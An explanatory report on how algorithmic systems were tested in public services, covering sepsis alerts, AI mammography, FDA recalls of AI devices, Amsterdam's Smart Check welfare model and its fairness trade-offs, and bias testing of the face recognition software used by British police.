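MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomised trial of sepsis warnings in its emergency department. Epic's director of nursing said in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that patients got antibiotics almost an hour faster, left hospital sooner and lived longer. The warnings went to pharmacists as well as doctors, so the trial tested how staff responded to alerts as much as it tested the model. The trial is still a reason not to dismiss the original version on its AUC alone, because even a poor model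 could speed up treatment if a pharmacist responds quickly to every alert.

Breast screening has better evidence of this kind. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their X-rays. In one group, two radiologists read each examination, as is normal in Sweden. In the other, software scored the images, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read them.

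The trial followed the women after screening and counted *interval cancers*, those that doctors diagnosed before the next screening was due. A study that counts only the cancers found at screening cannot show how many screening missed. Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, according to an ecancer report from January 2026.

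These results come from radiologists and software working together under real conditions, so they are much more useful to a screening programme than the software's AUC would be. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but they are so rare that even a trial this large could not rule out chance. Some of the extra cancers found at screening may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm. Finding more of these would raise the sensitivity but expose women to unnecessary treatment. The trial has not yet shown whether fewer women die of breast cancer, and radiologists in another country, using different software, might get different results.

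### What US regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not usually ask for a trial like the Swedish one. Nearly all AI medical devices reach the market through its 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that the older product may itself have had little clinical testing, so a gap in the evidence can pass from one device to the next. New kinds of device can go through the separate De Novo process, which requires independent evidence of safety and effectiveness.

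Some hospital software is exempt from the device rules. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), exempt software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation without relying mainly on the software.

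The last condition is hard to apply to a sepsis alert. Epic lets administrators see the model's formula, but a nurse with a deteriorating patient has little time to work out why the score went from 5 to 7. Loufek, Vidal and colleagues note in *Embedding Internal Accountability Into Health Care Institutions* (2024) that the FDA's guidance at the time treated a risk score for a specific disease as a device function, and that exempt software was not meant to support time-critical decisions. Yet Epic's original model had reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance, and in practice each hospital decided whether to test it.

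### Recalls and missing validation

If clinical testing before sale catches faults, devices sold without it should be recalled more often. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. In November 2024 they matched 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database and used the agency's public summaries to classify each device's validation as prospective, based on past data, or absent.

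They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall as devices with reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If 4% of the devices with reported validation had been recalled, that ratio would mean a recall rate of about 10% for the rest.

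Lee and colleagues adjusted for the year of clearance, the medical specialty and whether the manufacturer was publicly traded. Being publicly traded had an even stronger link with recalls. Public companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch devices too quickly. Another possibility is that large companies sell more units and have more staff to investigate complaints, so they discover more faults.

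The study did not adjust for the number of units in use, which could also distort the main result. Recalls of unvalidated devices covered about 12,200 units on average, compared with 6,500 for the others, which suggests that some of the unvalidated devices were more widely used. Twenty-seven recalls concerned physical or biochemical hazards, which a clinical test of an algorithm would be unlikely to prevent. Some manufacturers may also have done tests that do not appear in the FDA summaries. The association is real in these records, but it does not show that requiring validation would cut recalls by a similar ratio.

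A later study found a weaker link. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. Devices with missing information about clinical studies were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of the others, with a plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52. Ren and colleagues conclude that missing evidence goes with a higher chance of recall, but because the range includes 1, their figures are also compatible with no difference.

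Healthcare Brew (2025) reported that the US health department was "not able to confirm" the numbers in Lee and colleagues' study, although the researchers had taken them from the FDA's public records. The department did not identify an error.

Recalls are also a poor measure of whether a device works. They depend on someone noticing and reporting a fault, and an alert that misses two-thirds of cases may never lead to a complaint, because staff who get no alert have nothing to report. Epic's original model could not have appeared in either study, however badly it performed, because both covered only FDA-authorised devices.

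### The Mayo Clinic's review board

Some hospitals have set up their own bodies to review AI. In 2022 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, created a Software as a Medical Device Review Board for digital tools that Mayo staff develop. Most of the board's voting members are practising physicians from fields such as cardiology and radiology, and they work with specialists in law, engineering and regulation.

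The board determines whether FDA rules are likely to apply to a tool, assesses how it could harm patients, and recommends safeguards. Most tools turn out not to be medical devices. For these, the developers spend a few hours describing the product and its quality controls, and a regulatory expert reviews it in about 30 minutes. A tool that may be a device gets a full review, which takes about two weeks and includes at least one board meeting.

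The board's members are insiders, so they know how wards work and can ask the developers for more information. But Loufek and colleagues, several of whom sit on the board, describe its conclusions as recommendations that other committees and executives use in their own decisions. They don't report how often developers followed the advice or whether patients were safer as a result.

Loufek and colleagues list the lack of direct patient involvement in the reviews as a limitation, which they attribute to business risks and the fact that the products are confidential. *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* describes two other advisory boards at Mayo, one with patient and community members and one that considers whether an AI tool is suitable for clinical use. A favourable opinion from the software board therefore mainly concerns regulation and risk. A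 doctor who wants to know whether a tool works on Mayo's patients would need to see its validation results.

Few hospitals could copy this system in full, because many cannot afford specialists in medical device regulation. An editorial published with the 2021 Michigan study argued that health systems should pay data scientists to test models locally, just as they pay clinicians to adapt national guidelines. For a small hospital, the cheapest useful step may be to run a purchased model for a few months without showing its alerts to staff, and count the cases it catches and misses. Mayo's software board would not run this test on a product like Epic's, because the board was set up for tools developed in-house and leaves purchased software to the clinic's other review processes.

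## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: a pilot that ended the project

The hospitals that tested Epic's sepsis model could compare its alerts with what happened to their patients. Amsterdam's city government wanted similar evidence about Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city tested the model on past applications, corrected a bias it found, tried the corrected version on new applicants in 2023, and then ended the project.

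The city had good reason to be careful. The Dutch national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and, over six years, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

The fullest account of Smart Check is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the reporters the model, but privacy law barred it from sharing applicants' records. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the reporters instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. They therefore had to trust the city's figures. The reporters saw no sign of tampering,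 although the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

### How Smart Check chose people

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass a suspicious one to investigators. The investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting and sometimes visit the home unannounced. Payments may be late during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city.

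Amsterdam designed Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It was supposed to flag fewer people and find more errors among them. The city projected that it would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes preventing debt as the main aim, since people who receive too much have to repay the excess.

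The model was an *explainable boosting machine*, which calculates how much each input adds to a score, so staff can see why an applicant scored highly. It used 15 inputs, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. Applicants who scored above 0.56 went on to further investigation.

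Smart Check learned from about 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the label was partly a matter of opinion. If staff had been quicker to find fault with one group, the model could learn to do the same.

### Four ways to measure fairness

The many ways to measure whether a model treats two groups equally can lead to conflicting conclusions about the same results. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares four of them for the first version of Smart Check.

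| Measure | Definition | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | All flags, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags, as a share of applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

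Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the measures. Dutch applicants did worse on the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. New York City's audits of hiring software use a ratio related to the first measure.

Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure put too much weight on the model's efficiency and too little on its effect on vulnerable groups. The choice was reasonable for a city worried about harassing people, but it made the first version of the model look less biased than the false positive rate would have. Non-Dutch applicants had a 30% higher false positive share than Dutch applicants, but a 70% higher false positive rate. The false positive rate is the relevant figure for an applicant who has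 done nothing wrong and wants to know the chance of being investigated.

The city could not simply satisfy every fairness measure, as a hypothetical example shows. Two groups each have 1,000 applicants, with serious errors in 100 applications from group A and 50 from group B. A model finds 60% of the errors in each group. It flags 100 people in group A, 40 of them wrongly, and 50 people in group B, 20 of them wrongly. The false discovery rate, which is the share of flags that are wrong, is 40% for both groups, but 4% of group A face a wrongful investigation, compared with 2% of group B.

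Now suppose the developers make the model more cautious about group A, so that it flags 60 people there, 20 of them wrongly. The false positive share is now 2% in both groups. But a third of the flags in group A are wrong, compared with 40% in group B, so a flag is now more likely to be correct in group A. The model could equalize both measures by flagging 50 people in each group, 20 of them wrongly, but it would find only 30% of the errors in group A and 60% of those in group B.

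Lighthouse Reports says this kind of conflict is mathematically guaranteed when the true error rates differ between groups. But the example shows that two measures can agree if the city accepts unequal treatment on a third. In Amsterdam, reducing the gap in wrongful flags made the gap in the false discovery rate much larger.

### The first version and its correction

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

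The city also ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they replace people with a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The developers knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias, so they *reweighted* the training data, making some past cases count more than others. A common version of this technique sets the weights so that nationality and outcome are unrelated in the weighted data. For example, if the data had equal numbers of non-Western and Western cases, and investigators had found errors in 60% of the non-Western cases and 40% of the Western ones, a non-Western case with an error would count as 0.83 of a case and one without an error as 1.25. For Western cases, the two weights would be swapped. The model would then learn from data in which both groups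 had an error rate of 50%.

Amsterdam's team changed the weights in these directions, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the team had corrected only for nationality. Parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and the reweighting made this worse. The city did not notice, because it had not checked whether applicants had children.

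A researcher named Goedhart had given an early warning about such methods in a study completed at the City of Amsterdam in October 2020. *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, from the Dutch national statistics office (CBS), reports Goedhart's conclusions that formulas for making algorithms fairer "don't always deliver on their promises" and that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy depends mainly on the quality of the original data.

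### Approvals and a refusal

The consulting firm Deloitte reviewed and approved the project, as did the city's data protection officer and the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission. The city also assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights. The reporters do not describe what Deloitte examined, so an outsider can infer little from its approval about whether the model worked.

It then listed the model in the Algorithm Register, a public register of government algorithms. The entry, *Researchworthiness*, claims that Smart Check treats groups more equally than the existing process "on almost all sensitive characteristics" and judges applications better than staff do. Both claims were based on tests done before the pilot. The entry now lists the model as "out of use" but still includes both claims.

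The Participation Council, however, advised the city in March 2022 to stop the project. The council was an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. City staff had first presented the plan to it in late 2021, and two more meetings followed before it gave its advice. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member.

According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council objected to inputs such as year of birth, the amount of personal data used, and the lack of democratic control. It also considered it disproportionate to score everyone when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the city would process the data of 1,600 applicants to find about 48 cases of fraud. Smart Check was also meant to catch honest mistakes, which are more common, but a city can reduce those with a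 clearer form.

In response, the developers removed age and some other inputs, but they carried on. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. That may be true, but the council had also identified inputs that the developers agreed to remove.

### The live pilot

The pilot began in spring 2023 and ended that summer, though Lighthouse Reports dates its start to June. Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. Neither the reporters' articles nor the city's summary gives how many it flagged.

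The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The reporters also found that it increased the number of investigations, which the city had wanted to reduce, and that it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

According to the city's own, more favourable summary, the model appeared to be better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. One reason for the disagreement may be that there was no good comparison. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the old selection process. Both could be partly right, since the register entry indicates that staff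 checked the applications Smart Check flagged. These checks would have caught some of the model's mistakes but would not have shown whom staff would have chosen themselves. Any claim that the model did better or worse than caseworkers would therefore have to rely on figures from an earlier period.

How strongly the results suggest a new bias also depends on the number of flags. If Smart Check flagged 400 of the 1,600 applicants, half of them wrongly, and there were as many men as women, a 22% difference would mean about 110 wrong flags for women and 90 for men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. With fewer flags, chance would be an even more plausible explanation. The city could therefore honestly call the result inconclusive, but such a result was not evidence that the model was fair.

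### Why the correction did not last

Nobody has established exactly why the bias reversed, but a limitation of reweighting could explain it. Reweighting cancels the link between nationality and errors in one set of past cases, which the city had already chosen to investigate. People who apply in a later year may be quite different. If the link is weaker among them, the correction goes too far and the model wrongly flags the other group more often. Epic's sepsis model had a similar problem when hospitals used it on patients unlike those in its training data.

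The threshold was probably too low as well. A model trained on data in which more than half of the cases are suspicious will tend to flag too many cases as suspicious. Lighthouse Reports thought the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold, but found the reversed bias harder to explain.

The investigators' judgement could have added to the problem, because they decided which flags were wrong. If they were more inclined to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, they would have recorded fewer wrongful flags for that group, and the model would have looked biased against the Dutch. This kind of test can't fully separate the model's bias from the investigators' bias.

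### The decision to stop

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. The project was required not to cause unintended discrimination, and the team could not say with certainty that it met this requirement. De Koning and others wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Groot Wassink later said he "would have found it very difficult to justify" a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city council agreed with his decision in April 2024.

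The work had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. If Smart Check had saved as much as the city projected, it would have paid for itself in about three months, so cost alone was a weak reason to stop.

A stopping condition is useful because it commits an organisation before it knows the result, when it has less reason to make excuses. This one was strict enough to end a project that many of its staff still believed in. But taken literally, it would have stopped any model, even one much fairer than the caseworkers, because no amount of testing can rule out discrimination with certainty. Amnesty International (2023) had already concluded that developing algorithmic systems free of bias is almost impossible in practice.

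The city's court of audit had raised this problem a few weeks earlier and recommended that the executive discuss with the council how certain they should be that an algorithm is free of bias. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), the executive accepted the recommendation and promised that high-risk algorithms would be submitted to it for approval.

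A more workable condition would set the largest gap the city would accept and how sure it had to be that the true gap was no larger. Suppose Amsterdam wanted 95% confidence that women were no more than 20% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Even if the pilot found no difference, it would need about 460 wrongful flags to reach that confidence. In a live pilot, each one could lead to an innocent person being investigated. This is a strong reason to collect most of the evidence in trials like the one in 2022, when a flag had no consequences.

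### Whether anyone should get a score

The project's defenders can fairly say that validation worked. The city looked for bias, found it, tried to correct it, and stopped when the correction failed on real applicants. It was unusually open throughout, and the pilot affected far fewer people than permanent use of the model would have. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of deployed AI systems in welfare and employment are still rare, so even a failed project with published results is valuable.

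But the Participation Council had also asked whether the city should score people for suspicion at all, and the pilot could not settle that question. If Smart Check had treated every group equally and found twice as many errors as the caseworkers, the council's complaint about bias would have been weaker, but every applicant would still have had to give up personal data to a system meant to find a small number of offenders. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought it had used every tool of responsible AI on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea".

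Caseworkers also choose people for investigation on suspicion, which weakens De Zwart's objection, and the city's own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Stopping the pilot returned applicants to that process. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Van der Vliet agreed that the old system discriminated, and said the council had always thought so. A city that rejects suspicion as a basis for choosing people would have to check everyone, choose at random or check far less. Until 2007 Amsterdam visited every applicant at home, which was fair in one sense but very intrusive.

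The council's question was political, so it was for elected politicians to answer. They learned of the project only in March 2023, a year after the Participation Council had advised stopping it. If they had debated the question in 2022, the city might have decided against scoring anyone and saved much of the money, or it might have gone ahead with better public support for the pilot. Groot Wassink's reason for stopping left open whether a fairer model would be acceptable. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, worried that her colleagues would move on without discussing that.

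It also matters whom the politicians ask about using AI in welfare. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, who chose between a slower benefits decision by a person and a faster one by AI with a higher risk of wrongful rejection. People on benefits were more reluctant to accept the AI than others were. Those not on benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. The surveys did not cover fraud checks or the Netherlands, but they suggest that officials should ask recipients what they will accept rather than guess. Amsterdam did ask them, though it discontinued the Participation Council in 2024.

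### After Smart Check

Amsterdam does not seem to have tried again. In March 2025, Bodaar said of using AI to evaluate welfare applicants, "We're not going to do that anymore." The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but postponed it several times. Groot Wassink's 2024 letter to the city council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen* (Gemeente Amsterdam), announced a pilot that would add random checks to the checks based on suspicion. Adding random checks is a good way to look for bias, because they also show how often people whom nobody suspected have made errors.

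The Dutch debate has since moved partly towards preventing errors. In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* (Cursor, April 2026), the fairness researcher Hilde Weerts argued that it might be better to stop people from committing fraud in the first place. *Hoe gemeenten inwoners opzadelen met onnodige bijstandsschulden* (Jansen, 2026) reported that municipalities themselves often put people with low incomes into debt, and that more leniency and a better application process make recipients less likely to have to repay large sums later. Smart Check was supposed to prevent those debts, and neither remedy requires a city to predict who will make a mistake.

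## Testing face recognition for British police

Amsterdam ended Smart Check because the city could not rule out discrimination. In September 2024 British police chiefs learned that a test had found clear bias in the software their forces use to identify suspects from photographs. They made its settings stricter, reversed the change a month later and kept using the software. The public did not see the test results until December 2025.

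The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national centre for measurement science, ran the test for the Home Office, the interior ministry. Unlike Microsoft's law firms, it measured the system directly, and the government published the laboratory's full report. But the laboratory could not tell the police how many errors to accept or who should bear them.

### How a search works

The Police National Database combines records from all the UK's police forces. It grew out of an inquiry into the 2002 murders of two schoolgirls in Soham and went live in 2011. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, face searches became possible in 2013. Police now run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million photographs of people taken into custody.

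Police start a search after a crime, using a picture of an unknown suspect from a source such as CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera. (Axon's body cameras in Edmonton, by contrast, checked everyone they recorded against a list.) Software from the German company Cognitec compares the suspect's picture, called the *probe image*, with the custody photographs, scores each for similarity and lists the best matches above a threshold. A trained operator compares these candidates with the probe by eye and passes any confirmed match to an investigating officer, who reviews it again and looks for other evidence. Police are supposed to treat a match as a lead, not as proof.

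If the suspect is in the database, the search can succeed or fail. The *true positive identification rate* is the share of such searches that return the right person. If the suspect is not there, every candidate is wrong, and the right result is an empty list. The *false positive identification rate* measures how often the software gets this wrong:

false positive identification rate = searches for people not in the database that return a candidate above the threshold / all searches for people not in the database.

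A false positive directly harms someone in the database, not the person in the probe image. The wrongly matched person may become a suspect because of a photograph that police took years ago. Fraser Sampson, then the biometrics commissioner for England and Wales, estimated in 2023 that the police probably held several million of these custody images unlawfully, according to Computer Weekly.

### The laboratory's results

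The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test that used pictures of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. London's Metropolitan Police had collected the pictures in 2022 to test another company's product. The set included custody-style portraits, phone and camera photographs, and selfies.

The laboratory put one portrait of each volunteer among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white women and men. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose portrait was in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose portrait was not. With no threshold, the right person came first in all but three of the 3,513 searches, but a search for someone not in the database also returns a list of candidates, all of them wrong.

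The table converts the results at five thresholds into counts. The second column is out of 10,000 searches for people in the database, and the others are out of 10,000 searches for people who are not.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9,190 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 9,740 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 120 |
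| 0.80 | 9,900 | 270 | 4 | 400 | 550 | 990 |
| 0.75 | 9,950 | 1,310 | 240 | 1,860 | 2,370 | 3,850 |
| 0.70 | 9,980 | 3,260 | 1,160 | 4,370 | 5,100 | 7,160 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Black women accounted for nearly all the errors among Black people, with a rate of 9.9% compared with 0.4% for Black men. The rate was 0.1% for people over 41 and 5.2% for people in their twenties.

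The direction of these differences is clear, but their exact size is uncertain. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, and their false positive rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 15%, given the laboratory's margin of error. The standard error for white people is as large as the rate itself, which suggests that all their false positives came from a single volunteer. Dividing the rate for Black people by the rate for white people therefore gives a very unreliable estimate of how many times worse the software is for Black people.

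Finding no false positives at 0.9 does not prove that the rate is zero. If the 3,914 searches had been independent, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the false-positive rate at about 0.08%. But the laboratory searched for each of the 401 volunteers several times with different pictures. Counting each volunteer as one trial raises the bound to about 0.75%.

The Home Office reported that "at the operational setting used by police", the software found the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the database. It did not disclose the setting. In the laboratory's figures, the software finds only 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85, so the police were probably using about 0.8 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. The Home Office described the problem as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

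### How police searches differ from the test

The 99% figure comes from good pictures, in which the volunteers' faces were in focus and large in the frame. Their portraits also came from the same collection as the probe images, whereas a real search may compare a blurred CCTV still with a custody photograph taken ten years earlier. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* describes a review in which Scotland's biometrics commissioner and police inspectors found that a "sizeable portion" of custody images from 2019 to 2024 were unusable for face recognition.

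The national database is also about 100 times larger than the one in the test, which gives each suspect many more potential lookalikes. If each photograph has the same small, independent chance *f* of wrongly scoring above the threshold, the chance of at least one false positive among *N* photographs is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ.

If photographs were independent, a rate of 0.04% with 180,000 photographs would become about 4% with 19 million, and the overall rate of 2.7% would become more than 90%. These are not forecasts, because real photographs are not independent. For example, a blurred probe may score lower against everyone. But the figures show why nobody should read the laboratory's percentages as the rates in police work.

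The mix of people in the database could make the real gap between groups smaller than the measured one. Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe image, so a group's error rate depends partly on how many of its members are in the database. The test database had equal numbers of people from each group. In the arrest figures the laboratory used for comparison, white men account for 69% of arrests and Black women for 1%. If the national database has a similar mix, it contains far more potential lookalikes for a white man than for a Black woman.

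The laboratory also estimated who would be wrongly suggested if the probe images matched those arrest figures. At a threshold of 0.7, Asian people would make up 31% of the top-ranked wrong candidates and Black people 25%, although they accounted for only about 8% and 10% of the arrests. This estimate still used the evenly balanced database. The laboratory pointed out that whom police choose to search for can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's bias does.

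### The threshold goes up and comes down

Before it commissioned the laboratory's test, the Home Office had already tested a new version of the software in 2022 and found many more correct matches, but also more false positives for women than for men. It commissioned the laboratory's test in winter 2023, alongside work to increase the number of face searches significantly.

According to internal documents reported by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher match threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained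 that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision the following month.

The police had a serious argument for a lower threshold. Officers can discard a wrong lead, but if the software misses a match, they may fail to identify a rapist or burglar who goes on to attack or rob other people. In the laboratory's test, at a threshold of 0.9, the software missed 8% of the people it should have found. It found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones, so a threshold that removed the gap in false positives created one in missed matches. Amsterdam's fairness measures conflicted in a similar way.

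But the fall from 56% to 14% does not measure how many real suspects the police missed. In the test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removed about 7% of the correct matches. If the same was true of live searches, nearly all the possible matches that disappeared in 2024 were wrong, and the forces were complaining about losing false leads. When CCTV images are poor, though, the right person may often score below the new threshold, so the police may have lost many good leads.

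The council could have found out which was true by taking a few hundred of the matches that the higher threshold removed and checking how many had led to the right person. The figures that Wilding and Boffey published count possible matches, including wrong ones. Pete Fussey, a professor who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, said the reversal raised the question of whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". Users would not have to accept them with pictures as good as the volunteers', since the technology found 97.4% of people at a threshold of 0.85 with few false positives, but the conflict between usefulness and bias is much harder to avoid with bad pictures.

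Even if the test had measured error rates exactly, the council would still have had to decide whether finding more of the right people justified more false positives. If half the people searched for are in the database and the test's error rates hold, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 finds 415 more of the right people in 10,000 searches for white men and adds no false positives. In 10,000 searches for Black women, the same change finds 465 more of the right people but produces 495 false positives. A detective might find this acceptable because an operator will check every candidate. A Black woman with an old custody photograph might object that she takes on a risk that a white man in the same position hardly faces. Testing more volunteers would make the error rates more precise, but it wouldn't show whether the detective or the woman is right.

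The forces that used the software made this choice privately, through their own council. The laboratory had no authority over the setting, and no rule required the forces to stop using the software if its error rate exceeded a set maximum. Amsterdam had at least set its condition for stopping before it saw the results.

### Fourteen months without publication

The Home Office published the laboratory's report on 4 December 2025, the same day it opened a public consultation on police face recognition. Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than 14 months. At 25,000 searches a month, forces ran about 350,000 in that time.

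The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, learned of the bias only in the week before it responded. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

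The early results were reliable enough for police chiefs to change a national system in 2024, so they were reliable enough for the government department to share in confidence with the regulator responsible for checking that system. The department could reasonably wait for the laboratory's final report, dated October 2025, before publishing, but that does not explain why it kept the regulator uninformed.

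The delay also affected other people's decisions. In 2025 the police inspectorate for England and Wales urged forces to "fully exploit" face searches and to run one before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. Forces that followed this advice would have run more searches on software their chiefs already knew was biased. The public could not object to the lower threshold either, since hardly anyone outside the police and the Home Office knew it had been higher.

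Alastair MacGregor, the biometrics commissioner when the system began, had asked the police to keep him informed about face recognition. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that he learned of the national search function five days after it went live, when the database already held 12 million custody images.

### Whether human checks are enough

The Home Office and the police responded to the laboratory's findings mainly by pointing to the people who check each match. The Home Office wrote that officers had always made these checks, and the police reissued their training and guidance to remind users of them. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to documents Wilding and Boffey saw.

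Human checks surely remove many errors, since anyone can reject a candidate of the wrong age or build. But the software picks the faces most like the suspect's from millions, so the wrong candidates that reach an operator are often the hardest to reject. The checks would also not remove the bias unless they worked better for the groups with more false positives. If operators rejected 95% of the wrong candidates in every group, far fewer people would come under suspicion, but the ratio between the groups would stay the same.

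The test did not establish the true percentage, because the laboratory had left human checks out of its scope. The police were therefore relying on those checks to defend the system, although they were the one part the laboratory had not measured. The lack of reported wrongful arrests was also weak evidence, because people who are questioned and released may never learn that a face search was the reason.

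In early 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, while he was working at home in Southampton, for a £3,000 burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that a search of the national database had matched him with CCTV footage of a man who, Choudhury said, looked about ten years younger and had no beard. Choudhury offered evidence of meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime, but police held him for almost ten hours. His photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him after someone attacked him on a night out in 2021.

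Thames Valley Police denied that the arrest was unlawful and said officers had based it on their own visual comparison after the match. If so, the officers checked the match but failed to catch the error. The force also told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias" in the software, but an officer saw no need to raise the case for wider learning because a strategic review of the technology was already under way. The case shows that the software and the people meant to correct it could both misidentify an innocent man, though one case cannot give an error rate for the checks.

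The police and crime commissioners, who oversee forces in England and Wales, had been more cautious than the Home Office. In December 2025 they said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design".

### The inspection and the audits

When the Home Office published the test, it asked the police inspectorate to examine face searches, and the inspectors reported in November 2026. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by a company that sells face-comparison software, reports that police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74% returned at least one possible match. That share is much closer to the 56% before the threshold change than to the 14% after it, although the inspectors may have counted differently.

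According to CaraComp, the inspectors found that some officers relied too heavily on possible matches and made too few other checks. Some forces failed to record their searches properly, and some kept custody photographs that they should have deleted. The first finding weakens the Home Office's main defence. It is difficult to say how often officers rely too heavily on matches, because reviewers cannot count cases in which an officer did not record why someone became a suspect.

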